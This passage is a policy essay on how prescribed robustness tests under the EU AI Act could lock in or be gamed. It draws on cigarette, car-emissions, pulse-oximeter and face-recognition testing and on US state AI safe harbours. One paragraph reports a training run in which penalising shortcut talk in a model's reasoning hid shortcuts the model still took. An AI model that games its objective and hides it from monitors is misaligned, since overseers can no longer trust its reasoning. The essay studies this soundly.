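Two economists gave the standard account of why an established technology is hard to replace. Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that the QWERTY keyboard survived because typists learned the layout that offices owned, and offices bought the layout that typists knew. W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how chance can decide which of several competing technologies prevails.

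His model also applies to laboratories choosing one after another, in random order, between two robustness tests, A and B. In this example, half of the laboratories find A more useful by 10 points and half find B more useful by 20, so B is the better test overall. Each earlier user adds one point to a test's value, because newcomers can share software, trained staff and comparable results. Once A leads by 21 users, even laboratories that prefer B choose A, so its lead can only grow. The same happens for B once it leads by 11. Until one test reaches its threshold, each new laboratory is equally likely to choose A or B. The chance that A, the worse test, wins is therefore 11/(11 + 21), or about 34 percent.

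Citation removes the element of luck. If a presumption of conformity is worth 50 points and only A gives it, every laboratory chooses A from the first day. Switching then gets harder for the usual reasons. The provider of CV-screening software has programs that run test A, years of results from it, and staff who know how to document them. For biometric systems, notified bodies have trained assessors and issued certificates, which can be valid for up to four years.

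Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think the famous examples of this process are weak. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found serious faults in a wartime US Navy trial that had favoured the rival Dvorak keyboard, and pointed to a 1956 government study in which retraining typists on the Dvorak brought no advantage. They later argued that keeping an inferior product is a failure only if people could have known of a better option and switching to it would have been worthwhile. They also doubted that such failures last, because the owner of a much better product can profit by helping customers switch, for example with free training.

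The historical criticism is strong, and it sets a useful standard of proof for AI. A robustness test that stays in use for ten years isn't evidence of lock-in if nobody has validated a better one. The point about profit is less convincing here, because the inventor of a better test can give away the software and train the assessors but can't sell a presumption of conformity. The law therefore makes it harder for one firm to change tests alone, although the Commission can make it easier for all firms to change together by setting a date on which everyone has to switch, which no keyboard maker could do.

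To demonstrate lock-in, a researcher would have to show that people knew of a better test at the time and estimate that its benefits outweighed the cost of switching. The estimate has to include applicants, because they get much of the benefit while providers bear the cost. Providers' reluctance to switch therefore doesn't show that the change is a bad idea.

### Products tuned to the test

A provider who needs a certain score will keep changing the software until it reaches that score, and only some of the improvement will be real. Suppose the true robustness of different versions of the CV software averages 80 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 3. The test adds an error with a standard deviation of 4, because some versions happen to suit the particular misspellings it uses. Repeating the test doesn't remove this error, since the same versions suit the same misspellings. If true robustness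 and the error are independent and normally distributed, the scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and on average only 9/25 of a version's lead in the score reflects greater robustness.

The provider tries several versions and sells the one with the highest score.

| Versions tried | Winner's average score | Winner's average true robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 87.7 | 82.8 |
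| 100 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| 1,000 | 96.2 | 85.8 |

The highest-scoring version is more robust than a typical version, so the test has some value. But the score overstates that version's robustness by about 5 points when it is chosen from ten versions and 10 when it is chosen from a thousand.

The problem gets worse when the provider can exploit the test's error directly. If a month of engineering raises general robustness by one point, but a month spent training the software on the test's word list raises the score by five, a provider with a deadline will probably choose the word list, even though that doesn't improve the product.

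A measure can fail in this way by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent (passage quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

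Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This was one small run, and training puts far more pressure on a measure than a company preparing for a certificate would. Still, the measure became misleading even though nobody at Google was trying to hide anything.

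For products under the AI Act, a second test of the same property, kept unseen by providers, would show whether the products are getting better or providers are tuning to the prescribed test. If scores rise every year on the prescribed test but not on the unseen one, providers are tuning.

### Less reason to look for something better

A presumption of conformity also makes a better test worth less to the firm that might pay for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the CV provider could spend €200,000 on one. Without a presumption, the test might reduce the risk of a €3 million loss through enforcement from 10 percent to 2 percent, which is worth €240,000, so the provider buys it. With a presumption, the risk might already be only 3 percent. Reducing it to 2 percent is then worth €30,000, so the provider doesn't buy the test.

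A provider can even have a motive to avoid a better test. Under the AI Act, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must correct it immediately. A provider that runs only the prescribed test and passes is less likely to find such a reason. New York employers had a similar motive not to publish bad audit results.

Public authorities also lose information. To show that a new test predicts harm better than the old one, researchers need products that were measured with both tests and then followed in use. If providers' files contain results from the old test only, researchers can't make that comparison. The authority then has trouble rebutting the presumption, and the standards committee has little evidence when it considers a revision.

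The strength of this effect is uncertain, because providers have reasons to test other than enforcement by market surveillance authorities. Regardless of the standard, employers can still sue over software that doesn't work, and rejected applicants can still bring discrimination claims. A large employer might also insist on its own trial before it buys. A survey could resolve the uncertainty by recording which tests providers run before and after the Commission cites a robustness standard, and comparing these with the tests run by makers of similar products that have no cited standard. The survey would have to start soon, because nobody could reliably reconstruct the earlier practice afterwards.

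### Copies in other standards

Many European AI standards come from the international bodies ISO and IEC or are joint projects with them, as the drafts on logging and language systems are. When CEN and CENELEC adopt a European standard, their members must make it a national standard "without any alteration", according to the CEN-CENELEC draft on risk management. A flaw in one international test can therefore end up in national standards across Europe.

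To correct a weak test copied from an international standard, Europeans would have to persuade other countries to change it too, or depart from the international text and leave exporters with two tests to run. Other countries can also copy European tests. In October 2026, the Commission proposed reforming European standardisation, partly to increase Europe's influence on global standards, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). If that succeeds, other countries will have their own reasons to keep a European test. Outsiders who find the same test in five documents may count five independent endorsements, when one committee chose it and the others copied it.

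The clearest case so far suggests that copying has limits. ETUC reports that in November 2025 CEN and CENELEC sent ISO/IEC 42001 to public enquiry for direct European adoption, although the Commission had rejected it for Article 17. Europe may therefore have two standards on closely related subjects, of which only EN 18286 was written for the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* gives January 2028 as the publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission can also refuse to cite a bad copy, which keeps it from gaining legal force.

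Researchers could look for lock-in by tracing a clause in a European standard to the international standard it was copied from. If the international body corrects its test and the European version stays the same for years, copying has delayed the correction.

### How a revised standard replaces the old one

CEN and CENELEC review each standard at least every five years, and their members decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. Work can start earlier if the committee agrees. A revision goes through much the same steps as a new standard.

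A better edition of a standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it, because each citation refers to a dated edition, such as EN 18286:2026. A provider who switches early may have to run both tests to keep the presumption. When the Commission cites the new edition, it normally sets a date on which the old reference lapses, and until then providers can rely on either. Even after that date, a system already on the market usually needs a new conformity assessment only if its provider substantially modifies it. The old test can therefore affect applicants for years after it stops giving a presumption for new products.

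EUbusiness reports that the Commission estimates a standard takes six years to develop on average, and that its proposed reform would cut this to four. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* reports that the Commission counts slow standard-setting among the ten worst barriers in the single market. Revisions can be faster because the committee starts from an existing text.

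If the Commission cites a robustness standard in late 2027 and a researcher shows in January 2029 that its test doesn't predict failures in use, the old test could keep its legal effect until mid-2032 even if the committee starts on a replacement at once. That date assumes a year of drafting, another year from enquiry to citation, as EN 18286 roughly needed, and an 18-month transition allowed by the Commission. If the committee waits for the five-year review and then takes four years, the same transition ends in mid-2038. A formal objection could end the presumption sooner, but it would leave providers with no cited test.

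The committee also has little spare capacity. At its meeting in November 2025, the Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC. The working group on risk management had set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks to finish the main standard sooner. In September 2025, the technical board that oversees the work had stopped registering new projects that weren't directly linked to the Commission's request. ETUC explains that a working group must finish dealing with enquiry comments on the requested standards before it can start any unlinked projects. A better test for one of the requested standards would presumably count as linked, but the same few experts would have to write it.

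The reform might help with speed. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists limited adaptation to fast-moving technologies, especially software, among the problems that led to the reform. But the reform would also let interim documents support conformity while the full standards are still being developed, so some tests could gain legal weight earlier and after less scrutiny. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed to any of these changes.

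### The October 2025 decision

Between 14 and 16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional and temporary measures to have the AI standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if its public enquiry is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that the committee would then deal with the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would begin preparing immediately after publication.

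This makes the enquiry less useful for stopping a bad test. Even if an outsider showed that a draft's robustness test was worthless, the committee would publish the draft with that test if enough national bodies voted for it. Some experts on the committee raised concerns about the decision, and ETUC says the chair drew up a plan to take account of them.

According to ETUC, the Commission said in November 2025 that it would assess all the requested standards before their public enquiries. It had already reviewed a draft on cybersecurity and listed improvements the draft needed before it could become a harmonised standard, and the drafters began a thorough rewrite. This scrutiny is a real safeguard, but it comes before the public has commented. If an outsider then finds a flaw that the Commission missed, the Commission can still refuse to cite the standard, but it would be rejecting a text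 it had already checked.

No standard that the Commission requested appears to have used the shortcut yet. EN 18286 couldn't because its enquiry failed, so the committee had to address the comments before publication instead of leaving them for the next version. The risk management draft could be the first. EN 18274, on the skills of AI ethicists, may have skipped the vote, but the Commission hadn't requested it. It completed its enquiry in December 2025, and Portail Qualité listed it as published by July.

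### Does early publication speed up correction?

There is a reasonable case for publishing an imperfect test quickly. Drafts are confidential while the committee works on them, so few outsiders can try them. Once a standard is published, hundreds of providers run the same test on different products, and a flaw that the specialists overlooked may show up within months. If the committee waits, each provider builds its own test, becomes attached to it, and produces results that nobody can compare with anyone else's. The duties for CV software have also not begun yet, and a mistake found before they do would be easy to correct.

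Research on image classifiers supports part of this argument. Published robustness scores fell within a few years because other researchers could attack the published models. But they didn't need a committee's permission to use a stronger attack, and nobody lost legal protection when a score fell. Publication helped people find the errors, but it is much less clear that it would help them remove an error from a cited standard.

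The argument therefore depends on how soon the second version follows. CEN and CENELEC promised to start on it immediately but gave no date for finishing it, and the same experts still have most of the first versions to write. The one completed case also suggests that the shortcut saves little time. For EN 18286, the committee dealt with the comments in the roughly four and a half months between the end of the enquiry and the end of the formal vote. Correcting a cited standard would take about three and a half years even on the faster of the two timetables above. Comments on a robustness test may be harder to resolve than comments on quality management, but leaving them for the next version would save time overall only if they were much harder.

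## What happened when earlier legal tests measured the wrong thing

Laws on cigarettes, cars and medical devices have relied on technical tests for decades, so they have a track record that the AI Act lacks. In all three fields, laboratories could repeat the test and get similar results, but the test differed from real use in a way that mattered. Testing went better in face recognition, where public testers kept revising their measurements and no company's legal position depended on the old ones.

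### Cigarettes with open filter holes

EU Directive 2014/40 limits the smoke from one cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide. Manufacturers must measure these amounts with ISO methods, in which a machine smokes the cigarette. *A proposed cigarette emissions topography protocol reflecting smokers’ natural environment use behavior* traces the machine's settings to an American protocol of 1967. The machine takes one 35 ml puff a minute and leaves the filter's ventilation holes open, so clean air dilutes the smoke. Smokers often cover these holes with their fingers and lips, and they take larger and more frequent puffs than the machine.

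If clean air makes up 80 percent of a 35 ml puff, the puff contains 7 ml of smoke. If a smoker covers the holes completely, the same puff contains 35 ml of smoke, five times as much. A manufacturer can therefore lower the official figures by adding holes, without changing the tobacco.

In 2018 the Dutch public health institute RIVM published tests of 100 brands with a method called Canadian Intense, which closes the holes. Every brand's results were at least twice the manufacturer's figures, and some were more than 20 times as high. RIVM's *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023) used the World Health Organization's intense method, which also closes the holes and uses bigger, more frequent puffs. It found 1.7 to 17 times as much tar as the manufacturers had reported. The table shows four of the brands.

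| Brand | Tar by the ISO method (mg) | Tar by the intense method (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Red | 10 | 28 |
| Marlboro Prime | 1 | 17 |
| Boston White | 10 | 21 |
| Karelia S crème | 3 | 30 |

Karelia S crème has less than a third of the tar of Boston White by the official figures, but over 40 percent more by the intense method. If the intense method is closer to real smoking, a smoker who chose the brand with the lower official figure could inhale more tar.

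The intense method also has a weakness, because not every smoker covers the holes. *Prevalence of the misuse of ultra-low-tar cigarettes by blocking filter vents* (1988) used tar stains on 135 discarded filters to estimate how many smokers covered them. The holes were open on 42 percent of the filters, and only 19 percent showed extreme blocking.

*Nicotine Yield From Machine-Smoked Cigarettes and Nicotine Intakes in Smokers* (Jarvis and colleagues, 2001) provides more direct evidence. It estimated smokers' nicotine intake from the level of cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, in their saliva. Smokers of brands with an average official machine reading of 0.14 mg took in about 1.2 mg of nicotine per cigarette. Smokers of brands averaging 0.91 mg, more than six times as high, took in only slightly more, about 1.3 mg.

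In the United States, the test gave advertisers a safe harbour. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, stated in 1966 that companies could generally quote tar and nicotine figures from this kind of test. The National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that the machine did not smoke the way people do. The FTC withdrew its guidance in 2008. It said its main reason was that smokers change how they smoke until they get the nicotine they need.

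### The Court of Justice and the smoking machine

In 2018 the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation asked the national product safety authority, the NVWA, to take filter cigarettes off the market because they had exceeded the legal limits in RIVM's tests. The NVWA refused. According to Rechtbank Rotterdam (2022), the district court that heard the case, the authority believed that the directive allowed only the prescribed test method, and the cigarettes were legal by that method.

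The Rotterdam judges referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which upheld the directive in February 2022 in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20). According to the Court's *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the directive makes the ISO methods mandatory and mentions no others. The Court declined to consider the studies the Dutch judges had cited, because they appeared after the EU adopted the directive in April 2014. It also held that the tobacco industry's part in writing the methods did not invalidate the law. The Court observed, in a passage the Rotterdam court quotes, that a single method keeps differences between countries from obstructing trade. A single better method would also provide this benefit.

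Under the ruling, the ISO standards bound manufacturers but not the general public, because the EU had not published them in its Official Journal. This left the foundation one way to challenge the ISO method. The Rotterdam court relied on it in November 2022, when it held that the method was inconsistent with the directive, which defines emissions as what a product releases when someone uses it as intended. DutchNews' *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022) reports that the judges gave the authority six weeks to start ensuring that cigarettes stayed within the limits.

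The authority, the health ministry and several tobacco companies challenged that judgment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026* (2026) holds that people who have had access to the official ISO texts, as the foundation had, cannot demand measurement by another method. The Court's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) adds that such standards must be available to everyone free of charge. More people will then be able to check the method, but once they have had access to it, they can no longer use the argument that the Rotterdam court accepted.

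The case has gone back to a Dutch tribunal for a final decision. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), an account by campaigners, says that the authority and the ministry agree in principle that the method is inadequate. The European Commission can adapt the methods to scientific developments under the directive. In April 2026 it said it intended to propose a revision of the tobacco rules that year (European Commission, 2026).

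A limit of 10 mg has no clear meaning apart from the method used to measure it, so changing the method would also mean reconsidering the limits. RIVM found that no brand met the legal limits for tar and carbon monoxide under the intense method. If the EU switched methods and kept its limits, it would ban practically every filter cigarette on the Dutch market. If it raised the limits to match, it would appear to allow more poison.

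### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

Before a new car model goes on sale in the EU, a laboratory measures its fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions while a driver runs it on rollers, following a fixed pattern of speeds. The result counts towards the manufacturer's legal emissions target, and many countries use it to set car taxes. Until 2017 the pattern was the New European Driving Cycle.

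The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has published a series of comparisons between official figures and drivers' actual fuel use. *From laboratory to road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) used data on about 1.3 million cars. On average, cars new in 2001 emitted about 8 percent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test, and cars new in 2017 emitted 39 percent more. Fuel consumption follows the same pattern, so a car with an official figure of 5 litres per 100 km would have used about 5.4 litres if new in 2001 and almost 7 if new in 2017.

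The gap grew, so much of the official progress did not happen on the road. A constant gap would have been fairly harmless, because buyers and legislators could have added 8 percent to every figure. *From laboratory to road* (2014), an earlier report in the series, explains that the old cycle was not designed to measure average fuel consumption, and that manufacturers seemed to be taking advantage of leeway the rules allowed. For example, a manufacturer could start the test with a fully charged battery, so that the engine used less fuel to charge it.

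This gap is separate from the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. Volkswagen had illegally installed defeat devices, software that recognised the laboratory test and reduced certain exhaust pollutants only while it lasted. The 2014 report states that it is not meant to incriminate manufacturers. It also describes the replacement cycle, so work on a better test was under way before the scandal.

The replacement, WLTP, arrived in September 2017 and has a more dynamic driving pattern. newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2024) reports a gap of 33 percent in 2018 for cars with figures from the old cycle, but only 8 percent for cars with figures from the new one. These numbers exclude plug-in hybrids.

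The gap between cars' official emissions and their emissions on the road then began to grow again. Between 2018 and 2022, official emissions fell by 7.3 percent, while emissions on the road fell by only 2.3 percent. If the gap was 8 percent in 2018, those declines widened it to about 14 percent in 2022, which is the figure Clean Energy Wire (2024) gives. The ICCT had warned in 2015 that the new test might contain loopholes of its own.

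The carmakers' association ACEA replied, in Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, that laboratory tests mainly help customers compare cars, and that real fuel use depends on traffic, terrain and driving style. This is a fair defence of using the test figure to compare cars, as long as the gap between test and real-world results is similar for all of them, but a weak defence of using it in a climate law, which is meant to reduce actual emissions.

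The EU now also collects the fuel consumption data that new cars record on the road. The latest dataset described by the European Environment Agency contains data that 58 manufacturers and 22 member states collected in 2024. The Commission uses the trend in this data to assess how well the test represents real driving. If test results improve more than fuel consumption on the road, public authorities can see it within a few years without waiting for independent researchers.

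### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a finger to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Doctors use the reading to decide who needs extra oxygen. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, and a device that does not correct for this properly can read too high for people with dark skin.

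The international accuracy standard is ISO 80601-2-61. In the usual test, healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers compare the oximeter's readings with blood samples from an artery. Under the 2017 edition, the result is a single number, the root-mean-square error:

A = √[ (1/n) × Σ (oximeter readingᵢ − blood valueᵢ)² ]

A pulse oximeter's error may not exceed 4 percentage points for oxygen saturations between 70 and 100 percent. In its 2013 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended a stricter limit of 3 points for most finger devices and testing on at least ten volunteers. At least two of them, or 15 percent if that was more, should have dark skin.

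Suppose ten volunteers give 20 readings each. The root-mean-square error is 2 points for the eight people with light skin and 5 points for the two with dark skin. The combined error is √[(160 × 2² + 40 × 5²)/200], or about 2.9 points, so the device meets both limits. It would have failed both if tested only on the two people with dark skin. The formula also gives equal weight to readings that are too high and too low, although a reading that is too high is usually more dangerous because it can hide a lack of oxygen.

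Passing the test had legal value. An earlier version of the standard was harmonised under the EU's former medical devices directive, so compliance with it gave a presumption of conformity. In the United States, the FDA recognises the standard, and manufacturers can use results from the test to support an application to sell a device.

Doctors could find the error because hospitals often measure oxygen with both an oximeter and a blood sample. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared pairs of readings taken within ten minutes of each other. At the University of Michigan's hospital, when the oximeter showed 92 to 96 percent, a range that usually reassures doctors, the blood sample showed less than 88 percent in 11.7 percent of readings for Black patients and 3.6 percent for white patients. In intensive care data from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0 and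 6.2 percent. Race in a hospital record is only a rough guide to skin colour, but the two sets of data agree well.

The first reports of pulse oximeter problems in people with darker skin appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to Lipnick, Ehie and colleagues, as reported in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The 2013 guidance responded to the problem but was not mandatory. Researchers at Johns Hopkins later searched the FDA's public summaries of approved oximeters for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. According to Sleep Review, 25 percent of the summaries since 2016 contained at least one of the terms, up from 4.1 percent before the guidance. These figures probably understate compliance, because a company may have tested people with dark skin without saying so in the summary, but they show that hospitals could learn little about such testing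 from the public record.

The later response was also slow. The FDA issued a safety notice in 2021, held two meetings of outside advisers and published a draft in January 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA issues draft guidance on ensuring pulse oximeter accuracy across skin tones*. The draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (FDA, 2025), is marked "Not for implementation". In October 2026 the FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

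The draft calls for more volunteers, two ways of recording their skin tone, and a label for devices that perform comparably across groups. The FDA expects that some oximeters already on sale would meet the new criteria. If so, buyers who knew only that a device had passed the old test could not tell whether it was one of the good ones.

Sleep clinics also often use oximeters to judge the severity of sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that, of the breathing events detected from airflow, scoring based on oxygen picked up about 20 percent fewer in Black participants than in white ones. A clinic can therefore underestimate a patient's illness even if it follows the scoring rules exactly.

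### Face recognition, where testers kept revising the test

Face recognition software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. It can make a false match, where it mistakes two people for the same person, or a false non-match, where it fails to recognise someone. A stricter setting reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so neither error rate means much without the other. The ISO/IEC 19795 standards, whose first part appeared in 2006, set out how to measure and report both rates.

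NIST has tested commercial face recognition since 2000. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs they have not seen and publishes the results. *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results* (Phillips et al., 2007) compared these tests with earlier government ones, with the software set to produce a false match in one in a thousand comparisons of different people. At that setting, the best software failed to match 79 percent of pairs of photographs of the same person in 1993, 20 percent in 2002 and 1 percent in 2006. Much of this improvement came from better cameras and algorithms, so it cannot all be credited to testing, but the tests let buyers follow it.

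An overall error rate can also hide differences between groups in face recognition. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. For many algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times as frequent in some groups as in others. False match rates were often high for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, although several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces. NIST later published group differences in its regular tests, and ISO/IEC added a standard for measuring them, 19795-10, in 2024.

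Revising these tests was relatively easy. NIST did not need a committee's consent to report another number, and a company with a bad result lost customers at worst, because the tests did not confer a presumption of conformity. The testers also knew who was in each photograph, apart from occasional labelling mistakes. But even a good test cannot stop people from using the product in conditions that were not tested. Software that does well on passport-style photographs may still misidentify a suspect in a dark, blurred video.

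### The cases side by side

| | Cigarettes | Cars | Pulse oximeters | Face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the test measured | Smoke with the filter holes open | Fuel use on laboratory rollers | Average error for all volunteers together | At first, mainly overall error rates |
| Legal effect | Compulsory method for EU limits; safe harbour for US advertising until 2008 | Compulsory for sale in the EU; result counts towards emissions targets | Presumption of conformity under the former EU directive; support for US applications | None directly |
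| Who showed the error, and how | Health researchers, with saliva samples and other machine settings | Independent researchers, with drivers' fuel data | Doctors, with blood samples | NIST, with separate results for each group |
| Size | 1.7 to 17 times as much tar by the intense method | 39 percent more emissions on the road by 2017 | Low oxygen missed about three times as often in Black patients | False matches often 10 to 100 times as frequent in some groups |
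| Time to correct | 42 years in the US; not yet corrected in the EU | 4 years from the ICCT's first report, but the gap is growing again | No final US guidance nearly 40 years after the first reports | 5 years from NIST's study to an ISO/IEC standard |

The times in the last row are not strictly comparable. The American figure for cigarettes starts with the guidance, while the others start with a published finding. The car case also looks quicker than it was, because engineers were already developing the new cycle when the ICCT began its series.

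### What carries over to AI

These cases cannot show how often legal tests go wrong. They are well known because the tests failed, while thousands of standards for plugs, ladders and thermometers get little attention because they work. There may also be bad tests that nobody has exposed. Estimating the failure rate would require a random sample of standards.

Only the oximeter standard gave a presumption of conformity like the one in the AI Act. For cigarettes, EU law required a specific test method, so the Dutch authority could not act on RIVM's results even if it believed them. The AI Act is more flexible than the tobacco directive because an authority may rebut the presumption with other evidence, provided it can defend that evidence.

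Finding such evidence will be harder for AI, which has no independent reference like the blood samples, fuel records and saliva tests in these cases. The oximeter problem has lasted for decades even with a trusted reference. AI may not face the same delay, though, because retesting software, as researchers did with image classifiers, costs far less than recruiting volunteers and drawing their blood.

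Averages can hide poor results for a small group in AI tests too. Suppose CV software makes errors on 2 percent of 900 applications from people with local qualifications and on 12 percent of 100 from people with foreign ones. Its overall error rate is 3 percent, so it would pass a 4 percent limit despite doing badly for the smaller group. Testers can detect this without a new theory of fairness if they report results separately and include enough people in each group to make those results meaningful.

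The experience with cars suggests that a better test needs checking against real use for as long as the law relies on it. This checking is cheap for cars because they can record their own fuel consumption. It would cost more for CV software, because employers would have to interview some of the applicants it ranked low.

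## Legal protection for following AI frameworks in the United States

American safe harbours for AI mostly protect firms that follow a risk-management framework. The best-known frameworks prescribe no particular test, whereas the FTC's cigarette guidance protected advertisers who quoted figures from one kind of test. State laws provide the protection for AI firms, often as a presumption or defence about reasonable care, meaning the care a sensible firm would take in the circumstances.

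Under the EU presumption, an authority has to assume that CV-screening software is robust enough, whereas a presumption of reasonable care has a court assume that its developer behaved sensibly, which can be true even if the software ranks people badly. A state legislature can also name a framework in a statute without the kind of review that the European Commission must carry out before citing a standard.

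### Colorado's repealed Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. A company that fulfilled the Act's more specific duties, such as impact assessments, gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. Deployers also needed a risk management programme, and whether that programme was reasonable depended partly on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

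The Act also offered a separate defence, based on the same documents, to companies that had broken it. A company had to show that it had found the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, had cured it, and otherwise complied with the named frameworks or a recognised equivalent. For example, an employer whose CV software had been ranking older applicants lower could not have escaped liability by complying with the NIST framework unless it had also found and fixed the fault.

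These provisions never took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler, legislators postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer. A federal court had already blocked enforcement on 27 April, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. On 14 May, the governor signed a law that repealed and replaced the Act. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), so a presumption that a company has met that duty no longer has a purpose. The law also drops the required impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

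The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes its main requirements as transparency, documentation and consumer rights. When the attorney general's department published draft rules in October 2026, it said that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this statement does not bind future enforcement. The objection is fair because companies can't know in advance which violations an attorney general will find egregious, whereas they can prepare for a framework defence.

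### What Texas protects

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since January 2026. As codified in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), it creates "a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care as required under this chapter". Every defendant gets this presumption, even one that follows no framework. The presumption's effect is unclear because no other provision in the chapter requires reasonable care.

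The Texas Act's prohibitions most relevant to companies depend largely on intent. For example, the Act bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. If CV software shortlisted women at 0.4 times the rate for men, that figure alone would not establish a violation, although it could still matter under other discrimination laws.

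Under a separate defence in the Act, a defendant is not liable if it discovers a violation through feedback, testing or an internal review, or by following state agencies' guidelines. If it relies on an internal review, it must also "substantially" comply with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The Profile supplements NIST's main framework and covers systems that produce content such as text and images.

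So the clause protects a developer that finds the violation by testing, even if it follows no framework, but not one that follows the framework and learns of the violation from the attorney general. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reads the clause more broadly and lists substantial compliance with NIST's framework as a safe harbour in itself. The wording supports the narrower reading, but the clause is awkwardly drafted, and a court might adopt the broader one.

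The defendant would presumably have to prove both the discovery and the compliance. The Act doesn't define substantial compliance, and its defence, unlike Colorado's repealed one, doesn't expressly require the defendant to fix what it found. A separate rule gives every company 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general's written notice. After that, fines range from $10,000 for a curable violation to $200,000 for an incurable one, with daily fines if the violation continues. Only the attorney general can bring a case, so a rejected applicant can't sue under the Act.

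The defence gives companies a reason to look for problems because, unlike New York's audit law, it protects a company whose own tests reveal a violation. But it does little to encourage them to look for accidental bias, which the Act mostly doesn't prohibit. Companies rarely need a test to discover intentional discrimination, since they usually know what they intended, though the defence might help when managers find out that an employee deliberately set the software to reject a certain group.

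### What following a framework can establish

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. It groups an organisation's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST acknowledges that industry has not agreed on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and warns that metrics can be oversimplified or gamed. It therefore advises organisations to record which risks they cannot measure, and leaves them to decide how much risk to accept.

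This is sensible advice, but it makes compliance hard to define. Suppose the developer of CV software runs a misspelling test, records that it has no good way to measure how the software treats foreign qualifications, judges the remaining risk tolerable, and schedules a review for next year. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the developer substantially complies. Yet the developer's file would not show that applicants with foreign qualifications get fair rankings. In a lawsuit, it might even help those applicants by showing that the developer knew of the risk.

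ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to verify because an outside body can certify an organisation against it. Auditors examine the organisation's policies, responsibilities and risk assessments, for example, and check whether staff follow them. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) point out in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* that it is a standard for management systems, not a technical specification for individual AI systems. If a certified and an uncertified company sold identical CV-ranking software, applicants would get the same rankings from both. The certificate is better evidence than a developer's own claim to follow NIST, but it is evidence about the organisation rather than its software.

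### Liability protection for verified AI

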